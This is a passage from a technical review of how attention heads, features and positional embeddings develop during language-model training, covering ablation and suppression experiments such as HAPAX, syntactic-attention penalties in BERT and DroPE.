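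Muşat and colleagues then trained the model with only these three directions free and the other 16 fixed at zero. The induction head formed as before, slightly sooner, so the model did not need the extra directions for learning. As with Voita's layouts, however, someone had to train the full version to find out which directions to keep. Muşat and colleagues also prove that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it roughly four times as long.

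Both studies are about what an induction head needs in order to form. Whether other abilities need induction heads is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from language models.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

To complete a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model must produce "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Research on such tasks has identified function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding these outputs to a model's computation can make it perform the task without any useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

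To score a head, they averaged its output over correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which makes the examples useless, and replaced the head's output with that average. The score is how much this replacement raised the model's output for the right answer, averaged over tasks.

Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly on the function vector score. Ablating one group therefore also removes some heads that partly perform the other group's function.

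For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations twice. They mean-ablated between 1 and 20% of a model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. In the first round, they chose heads by score alone. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. In the second round, they spared heads that ranked in the top 2% on the other group's score, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest Pythia model. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Larger models therefore seem to need function vector heads for these predictions, at least before recovery training, and to have little need for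 pure induction heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally.

The result was reversed on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. This measure and accuracy on example-based tasks evidently reflect different abilities, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

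The evidence that induction is a developmental stage for some heads comes from eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head moved in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

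This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that function vector heads have to start as induction heads. Some never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that some heads do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of harm, which is evidence against this explanation. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training as a further test.

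### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to suppress induction heads directly, but the models still learned to copy because copying lowered the loss. When they added a penalty on prefix-matching scores to the loss, the model learned to copy by reading the token it needed from a neighbouring position. They also gave a smaller model's induction heads new random weights whenever their scores passed 0.3, and the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

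They therefore trained a model with a method called HAPAX, which leaves out of the loss any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the text. In "The cat sat. The cat slept", the second "cat" doesn't count because "The cat" has appeared before, but "slept" counts because "cat slept" is new. They trained two models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

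Which tokens are left out matters more than how many. A third model was trained for only 5,000 steps with as many tokens left out as for the HAPAX model, but chosen at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model at the same step.

Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, with five examples per prompt. In some tasks, the right answer can still appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that prevents this. They repeated the comparison with 2.8-billion-parameter models.

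| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8-billion model: accuracy on the 34 tasks | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8-billion model: answer kept out of the examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The HAPAX model did not do much worse or acquire these abilities later, as it should have if they depended on the sudden arrival of many induction heads. With the answer kept out, the two models began to improve at about the same time. The HAPAX model also developed function vector heads, and ablating them lowered its accuracy on these tasks. This is the most direct evidence against the stepping-stone hypothesis, because the supposed later stage arrived even though the earlier one was mostly missing.

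The size of HAPAX's advantage is harder to interpret, because the training teaches the model to avoid copying as well as removing the reward for it. On every token that counts towards the loss, the correct next token is one that has not followed the current token before. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

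In a prompt full of examples, the same punctuation usually comes before every answer, so this habit steers the HAPAX model away from answers it has already seen. In a sentiment classification test where the examples could include the right label, for instance, HAPAX scored 17.4% and the ordinary model 64.6%. When the right label was kept out of the examples, HAPAX scored 36.8% and the ordinary model 2.7%. The habit hurts HAPAX in the first version of the test and helps it in the second, so neither is a neutral comparison of what the models have learned.

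Tasks whose answers seldom repeat are more informative, because keeping the answer out of the examples changes almost nothing. HAPAX averaged 39.8% against 30.3% on four such tasks, including plurals and past tenses, and 6.1% against 4.3% on translating single words into English. HAPAX's tendency not to repeat the examples may still help a little here, so these results don't establish that it learns such tasks better, though they make it unlikely that it learns them worse.

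HAPAX also helps explain the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw. In the ordinary model, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped early in training, while in the model trained with HAPAX it got worse. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only from tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. Most of the apparent early growth in in-context learning seems to have been growth in copying.

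Copying is still very useful for ordinary text. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one trained with random tokens left out.

The experiment has several limits.

- HAPAX weakened induction heads but did not remove them. One head still passed 80%, and the gap in copying accuracy was smaller at the end than at step 5,000, so some copying apparently came back. A few weak induction heads might be enough of a stepping stone.
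- The main runs used one seed. Two further pairs of runs, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, gave the same general picture, with eight and nine heads above 80% in the ordinary models and one and two under HAPAX.
- The models are small, and their accuracy on many of the tasks is low. Harder in-context abilities may develop differently.
- In a stricter version, tokens counted as copies even if they only resembled earlier ones, which removed 52.5% of the loss. Accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. The cause could be weaker copying or simply less training signal, and the random control doesn't settle this because it left out far fewer tokens.

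It may be impossible to train a language model with no prefix matching, because previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as joining fragments of words, and later heads can respond to their output. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads in the finished model, so some heads seem to start with a slight tendency towards induction.

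The ordinary model also depended more on previous-token heads than the HAPAX model did. Ablating the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but reduced the HAPAX model's accuracy less. Ablating the ordinary model alone would have suggested that in-context learning requires these heads, but a model trained with a different objective relies on them less.

Transformers may still develop in stages during training. BERT, for example, may need heads that track syntax before it can learn grammar.

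### Adding copying instead of suppressing it

If other abilities develop only after induction heads form, strengthening those heads early in training might make the abilities appear sooner. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this by mixing short copying exercises into ordinary text. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The probability that an exercise preceded an ordinary text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end. Other models got exercises with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size trained with the same compute, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

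The exercises made the induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, models trained with the best of the three kinds of exercise scored 22.5 against 22.7 for models trained on natural text alone at 0.13 billion parameters, 23.9 against 23.6 at 0.5 billion, and 24.3 against 24.2 at 1 billion. Picking the best of three variants inflates even these small gains. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

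Sabry and Belz also ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This harmed in-context learning more than ablating random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. The exercises had apparently spread the same function over more heads, so each mattered less. But ordinary models develop induction heads early anyway. If later abilities require only a short induction stage, the exercises would have added little, and the hypothesis could still be true despite this result.

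Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave the copying job to a separate component at the output. The usual unembedding matrix produces a distribution $p_{\text{LM}}$ over the whole vocabulary. Next to it, a copying head compares the current position with earlier ones and gives each earlier position $\tau$ a weight $\alpha(\tau)$. The probability it assigns to a token is the total weight of the positions where that token occurs. The model's prediction combines the two:

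$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau :\, x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau) ,$$

where $x_\tau$ is the token at position $\tau$ and the model learns when to make $\lambda$ large. If "Dursley" occurs at two earlier positions with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0.6, copying alone gives it a probability of 0.48.

These models depended on fewer induction heads in their other layers, which suggests that the copying head has taken over part of those heads' work. They still learned faster than conventional models. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model reached its conventional counterpart's final loss 1.25 times as fast with ordinary attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens. In repeated runs at 135 million parameters, the gains were 15 to 40 times the standard deviation between seeds. The models also predicted tokens better than conventional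 models when they were not copying.

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to gradients. The copying head gives the training signal a second path back into the network, bypassing the unembedding matrix, where they had earlier found that most of the signal is lost. The improvement also fits the clamping results, in which Singh and colleagues found that turning a retrieved vector into the right output token became harder to learn as the number of labels grew. A model with a copying head doesn't have to learn this step, because pointing at a position already selects a token.

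The comparison shows that a language model can work well with fewer induction heads. It doesn't show that a model can do without copying, since the new head still copies. It also doesn't settle whether the copying head is needed for learning, since the better model still has that head and answering the question would require comparing models with the same architecture.

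## Syntactic heads in BERT and other parts whose importance changes during training

Early in training, BERT develops attention heads that link words to their grammatical neighbours. Soon afterwards, it becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether the second change depends on the first by suppressing this kind of attention for all or part of training. Models that never developed it did worse on grammar. Suppressing it briefly at the start gave a slightly better model, but the advantage later disappeared.

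### Measuring syntactic attention

In a dependency parse, every word except the main one has a parent, the word it depends on. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Chen and colleagues call the tendency of heads to specialise in such links *syntactic attention structure*. One head might connect adjectives to their nouns, and another verbs to their objects.

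To measure it, they treat each head as a crude parser. Head $h$'s guess at the parent of word $i$ is the word with the largest attention weight to or from it:

$$\hat{p}_h(i) = \arg\max_j \, \max\left(A^{h}_{ij},\, A^{h}_{ji}\right).$$

Suppose "ugly" gives a weight of 0.5 to "builds" and 0.2 to "nests", but "nests" gives 0.6 to "ugly". If no other weight to or from "ugly" is higher, the head's guess for the parent of "ugly" is "nests". For each type of grammatical link, researchers select the head that guesses best. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words whose parents the selected heads guess correctly, measured here on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. A high score means that some head follows each common type of link, though the model may not use that head.

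They measure grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%.

### The order of events

Chen and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. At one point, the loss dropped steeply for 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attachment score rose sharply as this drop began and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling.

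To date these changes, they looked for the step $t$ at which a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply, which is where

$$\bigl[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

is largest. If the attachment score at three successive checkpoints were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.35, the value at the middle one would be 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The jumps also appeared with continuous measures in place of accuracy, so they did not come from counting answers as simply right or wrong.

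However, the attachment score at the end of training did not correlate with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds. How closely a finished model's attention follows grammar is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model handles grammar. Attention that follows grammar could still have mattered earlier in training, or it could be a side effect of something else that improves the model's grammar.

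### A penalty on attention between related words

To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \left( \max_{h} A^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h} A^{h}_{ji} \right).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss for filling in masked words, $D(i)$ is the set of words whose parent is word $i$, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. For suppression, $\lambda$ is 0.001.

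Because of the maximum, the penalty for a pair of words acts only on the head with the largest weight in each direction. Suppose the weights from "nests" to "ugly" are 0.6 in one head and 0.3 in another. Training lowers the first weight until it falls below 0.3, and then the penalty acts on the second. The link can't avoid suppression by moving to another head, as copying did in some of Şahin and colleagues' attempts to suppress induction heads.

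The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss is for masked words only.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

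Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. The results support a weaker claim, since the model trained with syntactic attention suppressed throughout still performs well above chance. Its BLiMP accuracy is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5 points at 300,000 steps. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the same model rose from 69% to 73%, while the ordinary model stayed at 74%. It had apparently learned other ways to do much of what syntactic attention does.

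Promoting syntactic attention throughout training lowered the loss early on but raised it later. By 300,000 steps, this model had the worst loss in the table, despite having the highest BLiMP accuracy.

These runs don't show whether BERT needs syntactic attention for learning or for prediction, because the ordinary model still has it at the end. To tell which, a further run would have to let syntactic attention form and apply the penalty only after grammar has improved. If accuracy stayed near 75%, the model would have needed syntactic attention only to learn. If accuracy fell to about 62% and stayed there, syntactic attention would matter for prediction. All the timed experiments in the paper use the opposite order, suppressing syntactic attention first and releasing it later.

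### Brief suppression and suppression that lasts too long

With suppression, the loss bends earlier, at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the start of an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. They then switched the penalty off at different times and got different results.

- **Well before step 6,000.** Syntactic attention appeared sooner than in ordinary training and rose more sharply. Stopping at step 3,000 worked best.
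- **During the change that begins around step 6,000.** These models were worse than those released earlier or later on every measure. At 100,000 steps, the model released at the start of the change had the lowest accuracy on every BLiMP category except ellipsis.
- **After the change.** The harm was limited, but the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came.

The pattern was similar when every model had trained for exactly 50,000 steps after release, so the late-released models' results were not simply due to having less time to recover.

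The benefit of brief suppression is small. It lowered the loss at 100,000 steps by 0.02, and Chen and colleagues chose to stop suppression at 3,000 steps because that gave the best loss at that same point, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. By 300,000 steps, the models trained with and without it had the same loss. Brief suppression therefore speeds up training somewhat, but there is no evidence that it produces a better final model.

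Their explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions first, sometimes at the expense of better ones. Following grammatical links is a simple solution that helps early in training. If the penalty blocks it for a while, the model learns to use wider context instead, which may later give it a better basis for learning syntax. If the penalty lasts too long, the model comes to rely on wider context and can no longer switch to following grammatical links.

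Some evidence supports the wider-context strategy. Under suppression, the model got better at filling in words from a long stretch of text before it got better at filling them in from just a few neighbouring tokens. Its attention also depended less on distance. But grammatical links often join neighbouring words, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The cause might therefore be the loss of short-range attention rather than the loss of syntactic attention. A control run that penalised unrelated pairs of words at the same distances could test this. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may act on something closely associated with syntactic attention.

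They also describe the result as a critical learning period, a stretch of training during which a network must learn something or it never will. Achille, Rovere and Soatto introduced the idea to deep learning in 2018, after finding that networks deprived of certain features early in training could not easily learn them later. The later paper is inconsistent about whether its own results qualify. Its introduction suggests that the alternative strategy ends a critical period. One appendix says the term does not apply because the suppressed behaviour returns as soon as the penalty is removed, and another says the critical period does not persist in longer training.

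These statements are easier to reconcile if they are about different experiments. Syntactic attention returns at once after brief suppression and the models end up equally good, so nothing critical happened in those 3,000 steps. It does not return after long suppression, as a critical period would predict. However, the main comparison of release times stops at 100,000 steps, and nobody knows whether a higher learning rate after release would bring the structure back. Chen and colleagues also note that sudden transitions might vanish with a better architecture or better optimiser settings.

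### The same penalty and human reading times

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox applied the penalty to models that predict text from left to right. They wanted to explain why language models become worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, even as they get better at predicting the word itself.

The standard measure of a language model's fit to human reading uses each word's surprisal, $-\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability. One regression predicts reading times from simple properties such as word length and frequency, and a second adds surprisal. The fit is the gain in log-likelihood from the first regression to the second. If the log-likelihood rises from −1,000 to −990, the fit is 10.

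Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that this fit peaks after about 2 billion tokens of training. When Aoyama and Wilcox varied model size and batch size, the peak moved. On three of four reading datasets, it coincided with the emergence of syntactic and induction heads. The fourth dataset, MECO, did not show this pattern and has known errors.

For the causal test, they trained GPT-2 models with two layers of eight heads on 10 billion tokens. They trained some with the syntactic penalty, setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 or 0.01, and others with a penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads. They applied this second penalty on synthetic texts, each made by repeating one random sequence of 50 to 512 tokens until it filled the 1,024-token context.

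Both penalties had the intended effect. With the stronger syntactic penalty, the attachment score hardly rose, and stronger penalties gave lower BLiMP accuracy. This agrees with the result for BERT. Yet suppressing syntactic attention tended to improve the fit to human reading at the end of training. On Natural Stories, for example, the fit of the ordinary model declined after the heads emerged, while the fit of the suppressed models levelled off or kept rising. Results for the copying penalty were mixed. On MECO, it made the fit worse at both strengths.

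Ablating single heads in trained models did not explain the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether heads with more syntactic or induction-type attention lowered the fit more, using five models, five checkpoints and four sets of reading data. Some of the 200 correlations looked strong, such as 0.7 for induction heads in one small Pythia model, but none remained significant after correcting for multiple testing.

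They infer that the heads harm the model through their effect on later training rather than through their contribution to the output. If so, these heads would shape learning without showing up in ablations, but the evidence is weak. Ablating one head at a time can miss a group of heads that do the same job, and the penalties stayed on until the end of training, so the suppressed models also lacked the attention patterns when they made their predictions. Ablating all the syntactic heads together in an ordinary model, or removing the penalty late in training, would be a better test.

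### Two word-sense heads in Pythia

The adjective determines whether "lamb" means the meat, as in "She liked the marinated lamb", or the animal, as in "She liked the friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that carry this information from the adjective to the noun, and ablated them at successive checkpoints of two Pythia models.

The distance between a model's vectors for an ambiguous noun in two sentences partly predicted people's ratings of how related the noun's two meanings are. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, reached 0.15 in the 14-million-parameter model and 0.52 in the 410-million-parameter one, while agreement among people corresponds to 0.64. In the small model, most of the improvement came by training step 2,000 of 143,000.

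Heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 of the small model increased their attention to the adjective at about the same time, but they work differently. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly" but head 2 mostly attended to "of". Head 2 seems largely to attend to the previous word, which is the adjective in the original sentences.

The ablation set a head's query and key matrices to zero, so that the text could no longer determine where the head attended. A second version restored the head's matrices from step 1. Both edits were made at all 154 saved checkpoints, without further training. Compared with ablating two other heads in the layer, zeroing the target heads reduced $R^2$ by about a further 21% of the intact model's value, and restoring the step-1 matrices reduced it by about a further 33% of that value.

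Ablating head 1 did more harm early in training, and ablating head 2 did more harm later. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this "passing the baton". In the larger model, ablating the six most promising heads had tiny effects, and none in the layer with the best $R^2$. That model has 16 times as many heads, so other heads may serve the same function as the ablated ones.

The same ablation results could arise whether or not head 1 helped head 2 to develop. Head 2 might have developed at the same time without head 1. Head 1 might even have delayed it, by reducing the loss that head 2 could otherwise have reduced. Head 1 could also have become less important without changing. For example, if head 1 supplies the adjective's meaning throughout training and head 2 begins to supply the same information at step 2,000, ablating head 1 does a lot of harm before that step but little afterwards, because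 head 2 still supplies the information.

To choose between these accounts, someone would have to retrain the model with head 1 disabled from the start. Rivière and Trott's second ablation could be adapted to do this by holding the head's query and key matrices at their step-1 values while everything else continues to train. A second run would let head 1 develop and disable it in the same way only after head 2 had taken over. The final $R^2$ values below are invented.

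| Effect of head 1 on learning | Disabled from the start | Disabled after head 2 takes over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Head 2 needs it in order to develop | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| It holds back a better solution | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The last row describes the pattern that Chen and colleagues had hoped to find for syntactic attention. The experiment would need the usual controls and a way to identify the right head in each seed. Across nine further seeds of the small model, the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise, so disabling the same numbered head in every seed could easily miss the one that matters. The model has only 14 million parameters, which is small enough to make the experiment practical.

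Chen and colleagues cite one case where intervening during training did reveal a temporary need. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) studied neurons that respond selectively to particular classes and found that networks needed this selectivity only briefly, early in training.

### Features that form early and persist

Individual heads often carry several kinds of information at once, so Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked smaller units in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time (here, 32). They trained one for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features between checkpoints when they were active on similar tokens.

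About 50 features in each model were present at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. This criterion favours early features, since one that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at no more than three checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues required a feature to be present at all six, every feature that qualified had been there since step 1,000. They take this as a stronger sign of early commitment, but it follows from the definition, because step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints.

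Next, they ablated whole groups of features at the end of training. The two comparison groups were about the same size. One contained features that responded to a similarly broad range of inputs but had not persisted, and the other contained narrow features. The table shows the rise in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features ablated together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
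| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The persistent features clearly matter more in the larger model, but in the smaller one the intervals for the two broad groups overlap. Almost all of the harm in the smaller model came from ablating 19 features that respond to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Ablating the other 32, which mostly have recognisable meanings, raised the loss by only 0.001.

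Stecher and colleagues also say that the persistent features "seed" later ones, meaning that later features are active on tokens where an earlier, broader feature is also active, either directly or through a chain of such overlaps. By the end of training, 64% of active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were connected to a persistent feature in this way. But a feature for the start of a sentence will overlap with a later feature for "However" whether or not the later one needed the earlier one to form. Stecher and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational in their limitations section.

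Real dependence is harder to test with features than with heads, because a feature has no weights of its own to freeze. Blocking its direction in the residual stream from step 1,000 onwards might not work either, since that direction keeps changing. When Stecher and colleagues gave the persistent features in the final model the output directions they had at step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they ablated the features. The main thing that stays the same is the set of tokens that activate a feature, so an intervention would have to target that set. For example, a penalty could discourage the network from separating those tokens from others, much as the syntactic penalty discourages attention between related words. If the overlapping features then failed to appear, or appeared late, while a similar penalty on unrelated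 tokens had no such effect, that would be evidence that they depended on the earlier feature.

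## Positional embeddings removed after training

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed a language model's positional embeddings late in training and then trained it a little further, a method they call DroPE. The resulting model was about as good as one that kept its positional embeddings, and better than one that never had them. Nobody has yet run the same kind of experiment on syntactic or word-sense heads, letting them develop and then removing them to see whether the model still performs well without them.

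### How rotary embeddings work

Most current language models use rotary positional embeddings (RoPE). These add nothing to a token's vector. Instead, each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the query at position $i$ by an angle proportional to $i$, and the key at position $j$ by an angle proportional to $j$. When the head compares the two, only the difference between the angles matters:

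$$\text{score}(i, j) = \frac{(R^i q_i) \cdot (R^j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{q_i \cdot (R^{\,j-i} k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and $R$ rotates pair $m$ by $\omega_m = b^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$ radians per position, usually with $b = 10{,}000$.

A head with $d_k = 64$ has 32 such pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token, so its angle differs clearly between the previous token and the current one. The slowest turns by 0.00013 radians per token, or one full turn in about 47,000 tokens, so it hardly rotates between nearby tokens. Earlier work cited by Gelberg and colleagues found that heads that attend by position mainly use the fast pairs, while heads that match content mainly use the slow ones.

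### How a model can work out positions without them

A causal transformer, which uses a mask to hide later tokens, can compute positions without positional embeddings because the mask gives each position a different number of tokens to attend to. Suppose every text starts with a special marker, and a first-layer head attends equally to all tokens that aren't masked. If the head's value is 1 for the marker and 0 for all other tokens, its output at position $i$ is $1/i$, which is 0.5 at the second position and 0.1 at the tenth. Later layers can use this number as a position. According to Gelberg and colleagues, Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in 2023 that the first attention layer can recover positions exactly and that later layers can then imitate positional embeddings.

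A model trained without positional embeddings can represent the same kinds of attention, but only from the second layer on. In the first layer, a key depends only on the token itself, so no head there can pick out the previous token by its position.

### Why learning might be slower without them

Gelberg and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in the gradients. They measure how strongly a head's attention depends on position with

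$$P = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij} A_{ij} ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and the numbers $c_{ij}$ sum to zero for each $i$. To measure attention to the previous token, for example, $c_{ij}$ is 1 for $j = i-1$ and slightly negative everywhere else. Uniform attention gives $P = 0$. The gradient of $P$ with respect to the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, limits how fast training can create a preference for certain positions.

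Their first proposition is about a text that repeats a single token. Without positional embeddings, every position starts with the same vector, so all the values in a head are equal. Attention weights sum to one, so the head outputs that same value everywhere. The other components process each position separately, so the vectors stay identical through all the layers. Each query therefore has the same score with every key, and the softmax at position $i$ turns these scores into weights of $1/i$. Changing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ shifts all the scores for a query by the same amount without changing the weights, so the gradient of the loss with respect to both matrices is exactly zero.

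With rotary embeddings, the scores on the same text vary with distance, except in degenerate heads. The second proposition states that $P$ and its gradient are then nonzero for some choice of $c$. The proof picks $c_{ij} = A_{ij} - 1/i$, which gives

$$P = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Bigl( \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^2 - \frac{1}{i} \Bigr).$$

This is positive unless attention is uniform. At position 2, for instance, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 contribute 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08. Making the query larger makes the weights more uneven and increases $P$, so the gradient can't be zero.

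Real texts don't repeat one token, so the main theorem covers vectors that are merely similar. Let the spread $\Delta$ be the largest distance between the average of the first $i$ vectors and any one of them, over all $i$. If the spread at the first layer is at most some small $\varepsilon$, then with high probability over the random starting weights, the spread at every layer, the size of $P$, and its gradients with respect to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are all at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The constants don't depend on the length of the text. The proof has four steps:

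1. If the vectors are similar, so are the keys. The scores for one query then differ from their average by at most a constant times $\Delta$.
2. Softmax doesn't amplify differences. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the changes in the attention weights add up to at most $\delta$. Attention is therefore close to uniform.
3. Nearly uniform averaging can't pull the vectors far apart, so the next layer's spread is at most $a_1 \Delta + a_2 \Delta^2$ for some constants $a_1$ and $a_2$.
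4. For small enough $\varepsilon$, repeating this over $L$ layers gives a spread of at most $(2a_1)^{L-1} \varepsilon$.

The theorem probably has little relevance to real models. With 24 layers and $a_1 = 1$, the factor in the last step is already about 8 million. The assumption of a small spread is also doubtful, because the theorem applies to the vectors that enter attention, after normalisation has rescaled them. Gelberg and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that token embeddings start with very small random values, but normalisation can move close vectors far apart. For example, it turns (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01), which are only 0.03 apart, into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are 2.8 apart.

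Their measurements are more convincing. In untrained models with and without rotary embeddings, they measured the gradients towards attending to the current token and towards attending to the previous one. Both gradients were smaller without rotary embeddings in every layer, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

### Removing them late in training

For the main experiment, Gelberg and colleagues trained models with 494 million parameters and 24 layers on about 16 billion tokens of web text. They removed the rotary embeddings from every layer at once, at different points in training. All the runs had the same number of steps, with about a million tokens per step.

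| Steps with rotary embeddings | Steps without | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |

The first three models end with the same architecture and are compared at equal budget. Using rotary embeddings for the first 14,000 steps lowers the final loss by 0.09 nats compared with never using them. Keeping them to the end lowers it by less than another 0.001 nats. At this text length, therefore, nearly all of their benefit is to learning. After recovery training, the model doesn't need them for prediction.

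The timing of the removal also matters. The model that lost its embeddings halfway through training had 8,000 steps to adapt, but its final loss was 0.03 nats higher than that of the model that lost them at step 14,000. Rotary embeddings were evidently still helping in the second half of training.

Some of the advantage of late removal could come from how the experiments were run. Each result seems to come from a single run. The model trained without rotary embeddings used the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, as the model trained with them. Recovery training started a new schedule, with a peak of 0.001 according to one appendix and 0.0003 according to another.

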